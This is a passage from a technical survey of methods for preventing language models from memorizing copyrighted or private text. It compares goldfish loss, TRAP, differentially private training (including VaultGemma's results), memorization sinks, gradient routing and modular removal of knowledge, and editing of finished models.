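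Training proceeds as usual below the threshold. Above it, the loss multiplies the pull towards the token by 1 − w. The pull is half as strong when w = 0.5 and disappears when w = 1. When w is greater than 1, training pushes the token's probability back down.

The threshold also limits whole phrases. If the target's advantage is at most ε on each of L consecutive tokens, adding up the logarithms gives

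log p(span) ≤ log p_ref(span) + Lε, and therefore p(span) ≤ e^(Lε) × p_ref(span)

With ε = 0.1, a ten-token phone number can be at most e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely under the target model as under a reference model that never saw it. For a 50-token passage, the limit is e⁵ ≈ 148 times, but the passage remains very unlikely if the reference model gives it almost no chance. Most of the experiments set ε to zero. The bound holds only if every token stays under the threshold. The penalty encourages this but doesn't enforce it, so TRAP offers no formal guarantee.

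Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested the method on student essays that contained real names, email addresses and phone numbers, and on clinical cases that they had each labeled with an invented patient identifier. After training, they gave the model only the identifier and looked at the probability of the right diagnosis. They measured memorization by how well the most revealing of four scores distinguished private details in the training records from similar details in unseen records.

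On both sets, TRAP removed most of the memorization, and the model still predicted new text almost as well as an unprotected one. A stronger penalty reduced memorization to the level of an untrained model but worsened the model's predictions more. Differential privacy, which adds noise to training to limit the influence of each record, reached that level only when the model lost most of what it had learned from fine-tuning.

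Almost all the other losses and training adjustments tested, including the goldfish loss, barely reduced memorization. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the test used short private details, and how well the goldfish loss works depends on the length of the text.

Another test used 2,000 records, 20 of which required the model to produce a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Models trained in the ordinary way memorized these numbers almost perfectly, even when training stopped as soon as average performance on unseen records stopped improving. The 20 records were too few to affect that average. TRAP nearly eliminated this memorization with almost no loss of performance, but 20 numbers are too few to rank the better methods precisely.

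The released model learned from only half of the data, though in these tests it did better than rival methods that used all of it. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and the experiments didn't include an attacker who adapts to the defence.

A more basic difficulty with copyrighted works is that the comparison only works if each secret is in just one half of the data. Copies of a popular novel would fall into both halves, so both models would memorize it. The difference between them would be close to zero, and no penalty would apply. The developer would first have to find every copy and put them all in the same half.

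### Where the gaps fail

Near-copies are also the main weakness of the goldfish loss. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested 10,672 Gutenberg excerpts on Apertus, and 22 had a Rouge-L score of 0.7 or more. All 22 came from famous works that also appear all over the web, including Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution.

The cause was often as small as a line break. The hash covers the previous 50 tokens, so one extra token changes the result at each of the next 50 positions. If two versions of a poem break their lines differently, their gaps fall in different places throughout, and the model learns the tokens missing from one version by training on the other. At k = 50, a token has a 1 in 2,500 chance of being a gap in both versions, so two versions of a 500-token passage, with ten gaps each, would share only 0.2 gaps on average.

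Hans and colleagues recommend standardizing the text before hashing it, which would handle differences in line breaks and spacing but not in wording. The protection is therefore most likely to fail for the works that people copy and quote most, which are also the most likely to be memorized.

Gaps also protect less when the missing word is easy to guess. If the model gives the true token a probability of 0.95 at each gap instead of 0.5, the chance of reproducing the 100-token passage at k = 4 rises from 3 in 100 million to 28%. Better models predict missing words more accurately, and a determined user can try several candidates at each gap. When Hans and colleagues searched with 30 candidate continuations at a time, the model trained at k = 3 was still resistant to extraction, but models trained with fewer gaps reproduced more text.

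The light setting has a related problem with short text. At k = 50, about 36% of 50-token passages and 82% of ten-token phone numbers contain no gap. Even at k = 4, about 6% of such phone numbers have none. Apertus's developers replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers in the web text with placeholders before training, rather than relying on the loss to keep them from being stored.

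A model trained with gaps also retains much of a text's content. Continuations by a k = 4 model scored 75% on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 97% for an ordinary model and 5% for one that had never seen the text. Hans and colleagues conclude that such a model may still paraphrase its training text. This is useful if the aim is to keep the facts, but the paraphrase could closely follow a protected work.

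The goldfish loss can't remove what a model learned earlier. Before Singh and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 405B could already complete more than 10% of the control articles, and its memorization rose slightly even with the goldfish loss. They suggest the model had learned the ignored tokens during its original training. A company that starts from someone else's model can use the method to protect new documents, but not the books that model has already memorized.

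Finally, the developer has to choose k and h before training starts. For the larger Apertus model, this meant choosing them before a run of 15 trillion tokens on up to 4,096 processors. Hans and colleagues suggest using the loss only on high-risk sources or late in training, which would reduce its drawbacks but requires the developer to know which sources are high-risk. If the model memorizes a passage despite the goldfish loss, the developer must either train again or use another method on the finished model, whereas a filter needs only a new entry.

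## The case for differential privacy

The developers of Apertus discovered only by testing that the goldfish loss had not stopped the model from memorizing some famous works. Nobody can test every passage in 15 trillion tokens, or every prompt that might make a model reproduce one. Supporters of differential privacy conclude that only a proof covering every training text is good enough, and that it must protect even a phone number in a document no developer has read. Differential privacy comes from research on statistical databases, which sought ways to publish facts about a population without exposing any one person's record.

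### The definition

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure. The procedure has to involve chance, so that the same data could lead to many different models. Call it A, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains an extra item. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

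Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one item of training data can multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small extra probability δ. A result might be a model that completes a particular woman's phone number. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. The developer chooses what counts as one item, called the unit of privacy, which could be a sequence of tokens, a document or everything one person wrote.

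The inequality holds for every possible item, so the developer doesn't need a list of protected texts. It also holds whatever people later do with the model, such as prompting it a million times or training it further on other text, as long as they don't go back to the training data. The developer can therefore publish the weights without weakening the guarantee.

### Private gradient descent

Ordinary training computes a gradient for each batch of text, which gives the direction and amount to change each parameter to lower the loss. Private gradient descent, usually called DP-SGD, limits how much any one sequence can contribute to that gradient and adds noise to mask the contribution that remains.

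1. The program draws a batch at random, giving every sequence the same small chance of selection.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each sequence and clips it. A gradient longer than a fixed limit C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, so an unusual text cannot pull harder than the limit allows.
3. It averages the clipped gradients.
4. It adds random noise from a bell curve to every component of the average.
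5. It updates the parameters with the noisy average and starts again.

For a batch of B sequences with gradients gᵢ, the update uses

(1/B) × [clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_B) + σC × noise]

where σ, the noise multiplier, sets the strength of the noise. A separate calculation, the privacy accounting, adds up how much all the steps together could reveal. Simply summing the ε of each step would give a uselessly large total, so accountants track the probabilities more closely and take credit for the random batches.

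Google's VaultGemma, discussed below, used σ ≈ 0.61, 100,000 steps and batches of about 518,000 sequences. One sequence can therefore shift the gradient sum by at most 1.6 times the typical size of the noise in that direction. That shift alone would be fairly visible. But the dataset had 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion sequences, so each sequence entered only about four of the 100,000 steps, and an attacker doesn't know which ones.

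### What ε = 2 allows

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² ≈ 7.4, adding a given sequence to the training data can make any behaviour of the model at most 7.4 times as likely, plus about one chance in nine billion. Leaving δ aside, someone who thought it 50% likely that a sequence was in the training data could become at most 88% sure after studying the model. Someone who started at 1% could reach at most about 7%.

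For extraction the starting point matters more than the factor. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, consider an attacker who can prompt the model without limit but must finally submit a short list of guesses. They prove that the chance of success is at most

δ + e^ε × κ

where κ is the chance that the best possible list would contain the secret if the model had never trained on it. For a random ten-digit phone number and a single guess, κ is one in ten billion, and the limit is about one in 1.2 billion. A long passage of original prose is harder still to guess. But if an outsider could guess a patient's diagnosis 20% of the time, e² × 0.2 is greater than 1 and the formula sets no limit at all.

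Unlike TRAP's similar bound, this one comes with a guarantee, because the clipping and noise enforce it.

### VaultGemma

Until recently, the noise made private training of large language models impractical. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out how best to use a given amount of computing power. They trained models of 4.5 to 778 million parameters with 18 levels of noise and fitted curves to the results. The noise relative to the batch size mattered most, because a larger batch spreads the same noise over more gradients. The best private model is therefore much smaller than an ordinary one and trains on far larger batches. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training.

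More computing power also helps little past a certain point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, they found little benefit beyond about 10²⁰ operations. Improving the model further requires more data or a weaker privacy guarantee.

Google used a refined version of these laws to design VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained on the same data mixture as its Gemma 2 models. When Google released it in September 2025, it was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Based on its batch size and number of steps, VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of about 20 per parameter for ordinary training.

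The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a memorization test on roughly a million training samples. The model received 50 tokens from each sample and generated the next 50. None of its continuations matched the training text exactly or differed from it by 10% or less. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorized a detectable amount.

The loss of ability was large. These are percentages of correct answers:

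| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag (finishing descriptions) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google puts the gap at roughly five years of progress. Some of the difference from Gemma 3 comes from that model's newer design and training recipe, so the table somewhat overstates how much differential privacy reduces performance. Performance drops most on general knowledge, as expected from a method that limits how much a model can learn from any single text.

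### Privacy and hallucination

When a language model has not learned a fact, it often makes something up instead of declining to answer. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested whether private training makes this worse. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained. The model then had to write each of these articles from its title. An automatic scorer, FactScore, split the text into single claims and checked each against the real article. They also scored VaultGemma and other finished models the same way.

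| Model | AI articles: % of claims supported | Science articles: % of claims supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, no fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-J, private, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-J, private, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7 | 39.1 |

At ε = 8, fine-tuning GPT-J on the AI articles did not make it more accurate about them. On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included the articles and GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019, could not have been trained on them.

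The automatic scorer makes mistakes, so five graduate students also checked claims about AI topics. Among the better articles, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's at ε = 16. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the private models spreading their probability over more possible next tokens on the new articles, which makes wrong names and dates more likely.

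They also taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each one occurred. With ordinary training, the model learned facts that occurred once in each of 15 passes. At ε = 30 it needed 60 occurrences per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of them. These thresholds come from a tiny dataset and shouldn't be applied to pretraining. VaultGemma, for example, answers some trivia questions at ε = 2 because its huge batches dilute the noise. But repetition matters for VaultGemma too. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurred in only one training sequence but can generally supply one that occurred in many.

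Differential privacy is an awkward fit for copyright because it treats facts and wording alike, while copyright protects only wording. It suppresses a useful fact that appears in only one obscure report, but it lets the model learn the wording of a famous page that thousands of websites have copied.

### What repetition does to the guarantee

The unit of privacy is therefore critical. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) warned that, for copyright, the guarantee is meaningful only if developers divide the data into units very carefully. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a 100,000-word novel fills about 130 sequences. If the novel occurs once in the data, each page still has nearly the full protection, because its exact words are in only one or two sequences. The characters and plot run through all 130, so the model can learn those.

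Copies of the same page are more damaging. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-private for one item, then for k items together the general guarantee is only

(kε, δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1))

With VaultGemma's values, the protection of a random ten-digit phone number weakens like this:

| Sequences containing the number | ε for the group | Largest factor, e^(kε) | Limit on extraction with one guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
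| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 1 in 160 million |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 1 in 390,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 490 million | 1 in 18 |
| 12 | 24 | 26 billion | None |

For a passage repeated a thousand times, ε is 2,000. The guarantee can also weaken for a text that appears only once on the web, because it counts each repeat as a separate unit and Google sampled some documents up to seven times to give better sources more weight. Seven repeats give ε = 14 and a factor of 1.2 million.

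The formula holds for any private procedure, but it overestimates ε for private gradient descent. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) explains that the copies of a text enter batches independently, so they rarely all land in the same one, and a more exact calculation gives a smaller ε for the group. The formula also shows only what the developer can promise, and a model might still not memorize a passage that has no guarantee.

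VaultGemma did memorize some repeated text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, pointed out that a uniform sample of training text mostly contains passages that occur once, which models seldom memorize. They instead tested models on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 7.6% of them, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

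Some of those continuations may be good guesses, and nobody outside Google can check which passages VaultGemma trained on. But in one case the model supplied the second half of a SHA-1 hash, whose characters are effectively random and which no model could guess. The result is consistent with the guarantee, which never treated all copies of a repeated text as a single unit. Private training reduced exact reproduction of widely copied passages by about 30%, and it set the model's performance back by roughly five years.

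### Fewer copies, larger units or private fine-tuning

Defenders first reply that developers should remove duplicates from the training data. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that differentially private training protects well-meaning users from infringing if the developer has deduplicated the data for copyright. That requires finding every reprint, long quotation and slightly altered version of a work. Ordinary deduplication misses many near-copies, so the protection depends on a search that isn't guaranteed to find them all.

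A second reply is to enlarge the unit, so that the guarantee covers everything written by one person or about one book. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of doing this. One keeps at most k records per person and adds enough noise to hide all k. The other averages the gradients of each person's records and then clips the average, which limits each person's influence on the model however much they wrote.

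They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on Enron emails, treating each sender as a unit, and on book summaries, treating each book as a unit. With up to ten records per unit and the first method, perplexity on the emails rose from 19.5 without privacy to 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. On the book summaries it rose less, from 25.6 without privacy to 27.0 at ε = 8 and 27.3 at ε = 1. The ten-record cap also discards data, including most of the 5,049 records from one Enron sender.

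Larger units are harder to protect in pretraining because there are fewer of them. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, even with a loose privacy guarantee (ε of about 10), and there are far fewer than a billion books. Treating each book as one unit also doesn't protect passages copied into other people's reviews and web pages.

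The least demanding option is to pretrain normally on public text and use private gradient descent only for fine-tuning on sensitive data. A 2023 review, *Advancing Differential Privacy*, reported "only modest drops in utility" from this approach, and researchers are still improving it. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), a better choice of public pretraining text lowered perplexity on the Enron emails by about 13% compared with an equal mix of sources, at ε = 1.

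When only fine-tuning is differentially private, the guarantee does not cover the pretraining data, which contains most of the books and news articles. Private fine-tuning also does not erase what the model has already memorized. *Position* (2022), a critique of this approach, warns that calling such models "private" could mislead the public, because text scraped from the web contains private material.

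A developer could avoid that problem by pretraining on openly licensed text and adding the protected books only in differentially private fine-tuning. However, the model might then learn little from the books, judging by the fine-tuning tests of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues and Ramesh and colleagues.

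## The case for storing protected text in removable parts of the model

The goldfish loss and differential privacy both keep a model from storing a text by limiting what it can learn from that text. Another approach lets the model memorize text during training but tries to confine the memorized text to known parameters. If this works, the developer can delete those parameters before release, and the remaining ones would keep the grammar, facts and style that the model learned from the same texts.

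If protected text is stored in parameters that can be deleted, training doesn't have to skip tokens or add noise. Nobody can switch a deleted parameter back on, so the protection should also hold when the weights are public. But this works only if memorized text and general ability are stored in different parameters, and ordinary training does little to separate them.

### Why deletion after ordinary training is hard

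In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested whether one can find and delete memorized text in a model trained in the usual way. They looked for it in the model's neurons, each of which computes one number from its layer's input. They trained a model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 simple children's stories, each shown once, and another 100 stories, each shown 128 times. For comparison, they trained a second model whose repeated texts contained strings of random tokens.

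They then used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for each memorized text, and switched those neurons off. One method, which traces how much each neuron contributes to the reproduced tokens, removed the random strings with little harm to the model but removed much less of the ordinary stories. The other method, pruning, did more damage to the model in both cases. Novels resemble the ordinary stories, so they are probably harder to delete than phone numbers, which resemble the random strings.

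Ghosal and colleagues call the cause entanglement: the same parameters serve both the memorized text and general ability. They also prove that training prefers this arrangement in a much simpler model, a linear network with two layers. The network already uses k directions (patterns in its input) for general prediction, with strengths σ₁ to σₖ. Storing one repeated example requires an additional strength Δ. The network could put all of it in an unused direction, where deleting it would affect nothing else. But training of this kind ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared strengths, and the two options increase that sum by different amounts:

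- separate storage: Δ²
- spread over the k old directions and one new one: at most (Δ² + 2Δ × (σ₁ + … + σₖ)) / (k + 1)

With three old directions of strength 0.1 and Δ = 2, separate storage adds 4 and spreading adds 1.3, so training does not produce separate storage. The proof assumes that the spread-out solution fits the data and that the old strengths are small. It also assumes a linear model, and real language models aren't linear. There is also evidence against the proof's conclusion. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that intervening on a small set of parameters in the Pythia models, mostly in the lower layers, removed memorization after training.

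### Gradient routing and its two failures

One remedy is to decide in advance which parameters each text can change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) does this by masking gradients, while the model still processes every text in the usual way. In the main version, the developer adds extra neurons before training, directs most of the updates from chosen text into them, and deletes those neurons after training.

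Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a small model by trying to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of those stories were labelled, gradient routing reduced this ability more than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. They attribute this to absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from the labelled stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones. The prediction error on the unlabelled stories is then small, so the rest of the model learns little about forests from them.

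However, deletion can also harm performance on unrelated text. In a model with 700 million parameters, researchers directed 20 words and word parts from virology into 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons increased the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general educational text. The difference became clear only after some repair training on general text and an attempt to teach the virology back from two examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on general text.

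Ghosal and colleagues applied the same idea to memorization. Repeated texts could change only the memorization neurons, and all other texts could change only the general neurons. Even before any neurons were deleted, this model predicted new stories much worse than an ordinary model did, because its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated texts.

Deleting the memorization neurons then made the predictions worse, and the damage grew as training continued. The masks controlled which neurons changed, but every neuron still contributed to every prediction. Suppose the right output for an ordinary sentence is 10 and the memorization neurons happen to add 3. The general neurons learn to supply the other 7, so the output falls to 7 when the memorization neurons are deleted. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation, and they prove for a simplified network that it prevents deletion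 from recovering the model that training without the memorized text would have produced.

### How memorization sinks work

The paper's own method drops strict separation and lets all texts train the shared neurons. It relies on the model's tendency to forget a particular text while training on others.

1. The developer divides the neurons in each layer into shared neurons and a pool of sinks. In the small experiments 70% were shared, which leaves a pool of about 1,230 sinks in a layer of 4,096 neurons.
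2. Every training text has an identifier, and all copies of a text have the same one. A fixed rule turns the identifier into a selection of about 30% of the pool, or some 370 sinks per layer.
3. When the model trains on a text, the shared neurons and that text's sinks are on. The other sinks are off. The update changes everything that is on.
4. Before the text comes round again, the model trains on many others. They all change the shared neurons, which lose most of what was specific to the first text. Each of its sinks is off for about 70% of the other texts, so the sinks retain more.
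5. When the text recurs, its sinks already predict much of it. The loss is low and so is the pressure on the shared neurons to learn the wording again.
6. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

The shared neurons retain what many texts have in common because other texts keep reinforcing it. They also co-adapt less with the sinks, because they work with different sets of sinks and can't come to depend on any one of them.

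Ghosal and colleagues tested this account by repeating a single story every 40 training steps. Late in an ordinary training run, the loss on the story still swung widely as the model forgot and relearned it. With sinks, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower, as one would expect if the sinks were retaining the story between repetitions.

### What the experiments found

An ordinary model reached a loss close to zero on the 100 repeated stories. Deleting the sinks from a model that had them raised its loss on those stories to roughly two-thirds the loss of a model that had not memorized the stories. After the deletion, it predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary model did.

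The larger experiments used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text. The training data also included a few children's stories, repeated because the data otherwise contained too little of that kind of writing. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. In a model trained with sinks, deleting them closed more than half of that gap. That model also predicted new stories better than one trained on each story only once, so its shared neurons had learned something general from the repetition.

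Closing half the gap in loss between memorized and new stories makes a model much less likely to reproduce a long passage. Suppose a model's loss is 1.5 per token on new stories and 200 times lower, 0.0075, on memorized ones. It then reproduces a memorized 50-token passage 69% of the time. At the midpoint, about 0.75 per token, the chance is less than one in ten thousand trillion. For a ten-token string, the chance at the midpoint is about one in 1,900, compared with one in 3.3 million for a string the model never saw. These losses are averages, and a few passages could remain far more exposed. Ghosal and colleagues measured the loss and did not try to extract the stories with adversarial prompts.

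In further tests with the small model, switching on 70% of the pool for each text instead of 30% made the method fail, presumably because other texts then overwrote the sinks too often. Smaller models lost more of their general ability. The method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had a wrong identifier, but at 50% it isolated the stories much less effectively.

### Deleting one source at a time

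Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, adapted the sinks so that the operator can switch off a single source, such as an article whose publisher complains, without deleting everything the model has memorized. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of those sinks.

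The test compared the probability of a correct answer with that of plausible wrong ones. When the researchers replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, the model mostly lost the facts that appeared only in the first article and kept those that other articles also reported. A model retrained without the article gave close to the same result. Two unlearning methods, which train a finished model to forget, damaged related facts about as fast as the targeted ones. In a separate case study, a model with the sinks for the Harry Potter books switched off resisted attempts at extraction. It also resisted further training that reversed conventional unlearning in fewer than ten steps. The model matched an ordinary one on standard benchmarks.

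Switching off an article's sinks leaves them in the weights, so anyone who has the weights and the article's identifier can switch them on again. The developer can permanently set those neurons to zero, but other articles share them. Each article occupies a random 1.25% of the pool, so deleting 55 unrelated articles this way would destroy about half of it. Switching off sinks article by article therefore suits a company that runs its own model. A developer who publishes the weights would do better to delete the whole pool, although this also removes every fact stored only in the sinks.

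### Removing a whole subject

The largest tests of removable parts have a different aim, which is to take dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduce selective gradient masking, a version of gradient routing that also deals with co-adaptation. They reserve a few neurons and one attention head (a unit that relates tokens to one another) in each layer. If the aim is to remove biology, training follows these rules:

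| Training text | Reserved parameters while the model reads it | What the text can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as biology | On | Reserved parameters only |
| Labelled as another subject | Off | All other parameters |
| No label | On | Everything |

The rule for other subjects teaches the rest of the model to work without the reserved parameters.

They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia in this way and compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed articles on biology, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text as well as each of these models does, so a higher figure means the model predicts that text less well.

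| Test articles | Selective masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filtered models improved on general subjects because they used the computing power saved by filtering to train on those subjects. Selective masking removed the most biology knowledge and reduced general training efficiency by about 5%, but performance on neighbouring subjects fell considerably. Relearning biology then took 350 training steps, as many as after strict filtering, compared with only 50 after conventional unlearning.

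Missing labels did little harm. In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens, 20% of a bilingual model's Spanish training text, unlabeled and then removed Spanish from the model. Its remaining Spanish ability was about that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage into the rest of the model was equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabeled text. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

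*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters, using a small removable module for each of four subjects, such as virology. At every size, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject. When half the training data had no labels, an 800-million-parameter model without its modules predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data predicted them as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, because the filter let the unlabelled texts through.

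### Moving knowledge into removable experts

These methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from already trained mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to every mixture-of-experts layer, copied from existing experts that are used more for hazardous texts than for general ones. During further training, hazardous texts change only the new experts, and general texts bypass them. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies light conventional unlearning to clean up what remains.

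The results below are for Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters. The first column of scores is for multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%, and the second is for a broad test of general knowledge.

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| Clean-up only, applied to the original | 41.6 | 81.8 |
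| New experts deleted, then clean-up | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| The same, with the experts put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |

Putting the experts back restores nearly all the hazardous knowledge, so they hold it. But deleting them removes less than half of it, which suggests that much of it also remained in the rest of the model. The clean-up accounts for most of the fall in the score.

The experts make more difference when training continues. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions without life-science material. The score of the model that had received only the clean-up rose from 41.6 to 78.8. The REX model ended at 42.8 when the developer kept the experts attached during fine-tuning and deleted them afterwards. But when the experts had been deleted before fine-tuning, as they would be for anyone who downloads the released model, its score rose from 32.4 to 63.0.

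### From a subject to the wording of a book

A developer includes a novel in the training data to improve the model's prose and knowledge, so a method for removing the protected text should preserve those gains. Methods for removing biology have a different goal, which is to leave the model unable to predict biology texts. Under selective masking, the permanent parameters learn nothing directly from a labelled text, so labelling a novel for removal would produce roughly the same model as leaving it out of the training data. Memorization sinks are the closest fit for protected material because, of these methods, only they let the permanent parameters learn from every text. When Shilov and colleagues tried a variant of their method that resembles memorization sinks, it preserved more general knowledge but removed biology less effectively for a given loss of ability. This is expected if sinks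 collect what is specific to one text.

Absorption may also help less with wording. An unlabelled Spanish sentence shares vocabulary and grammar with the labelled Spanish, so the reserved parameters can predict much of it. Labelled pages give little help in predicting the exact words of an unlabelled page of a novel. Another copy of the same page could be absorbed, but only if the right neurons are on. With memorization sinks, a copy with the wrong identifier switches on only about 30% of the correct sinks by chance, or about 1% with the Wikipedia settings.

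The sinks also collect whatever is specific to a source, both wording and facts. The Wikipedia experiment measured the loss of facts that only one article contained. Copyright didn't require removing those facts, although removing facts is the aim when the text contains personal data.

The way the developer assigns identifiers determines what counts as specific. If each novel by an author has its own identifier, the author's style recurs under several identifiers and the shared neurons can learn it. If all the novels share one identifier, the sinks may store much of the style along with the plots. This choice resembles choosing the unit of privacy in differential privacy.

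### Labels, near-copies and scale

Memorization sinks don't require anyone to decide which texts are protected, since every text has an identifier. The developer also doesn't have to store each text's selection of sinks, because a random-number generator can recreate it from the text's identifier. The hard part is recognizing that two texts are the same. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, the size used for Apertus, contains about 15 billion sequences of 1,000 tokens, and a program would have to group all the copies among them.

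Exact matching would give a copy a new identifier if even a line break changed. Some repeated sequences in the Pile have more near-duplicates than exact copies. For those sequences, over half of the copies would get a different identifier from the original, which is about the error rate at which the sinks stopped working well. Looser matching would catch more copies, but it would take longer and could group different texts that are only similar.

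Even perfect grouping of documents would miss quotations. A review that quotes a paragraph of a novel has the review's identifier, and a famous paragraph appears in thousands of such documents. Its wording is then common to many sources, and the shared neurons are meant to learn what sources have in common. The goldfish loss and differential privacy also protect famous passages least.

Nobody has yet tested memorization sinks on a model of commercial size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 billion tokens, several thousand times fewer than Apertus did. The Wikipedia model trained on about 32 billion tokens, all from one unusually tidy source where each article's title serves as its identifier. REX has succeeded on much larger models, but only at removing subjects. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether post-training would strengthen the separation or undo it, and they warn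 that building such a system into commercial training would take a lot of work.

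## The case for editing the finished model

The goldfish loss, private pretraining and memorization sinks have to be in place before training starts. But the models people use today are already trained, and nobody will repeat a run of 15 trillion tokens to stop a model from reproducing one novel. Supporters of editing argue that a remedy has to work on finished weights and take little enough compute to repeat whenever someone complains.

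They also argue for a narrow target. Reproducing the exact wording of a passage harms its author, and linking a private person's name to a fact harms that person. An edit that disrupts only the wording or the link could leave everything else the model has learned intact.

### A narrower aim than unlearning

Unlearning a subject involves removing many facts about it. *ICCU* (2026) points out that to unlearn one fictional author from a standard test set, a developer has to remove the author's birthplace, parents and books along with the name.

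Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Obliviate*, set a smaller goal that they call unmemorization. The edited model should still be able to identify Harry Potter and answer questions about the books, but not recite them. Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, make a similar distinction for personal data. A woman's name and a date in 1971 are each harmless to the model's owner, so the edit only needs to remove the connection between them.

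This narrower aim fits copyright law fairly well, since the law doesn't protect facts. It should also do less damage than unlearning did in the CoTaEval comparison, because a method that keeps the facts has less to remove.

### Training the model to prefer a paraphrase

*ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) uses preference training, a common form of post-training that teaches a model to favour one version of a text over another.

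1. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents and compared its next 32 tokens with the real ones.
2. They kept the 16,000 passages that it reproduced most closely.
3. A larger model paraphrased each passage.
4. They trained the original model to prefer the paraphrase y to the memorized passage x.

The loss for each pair is

−log σ( β log [p(y) / p₀(y)] − β log [p(x) / p₀(x)] )

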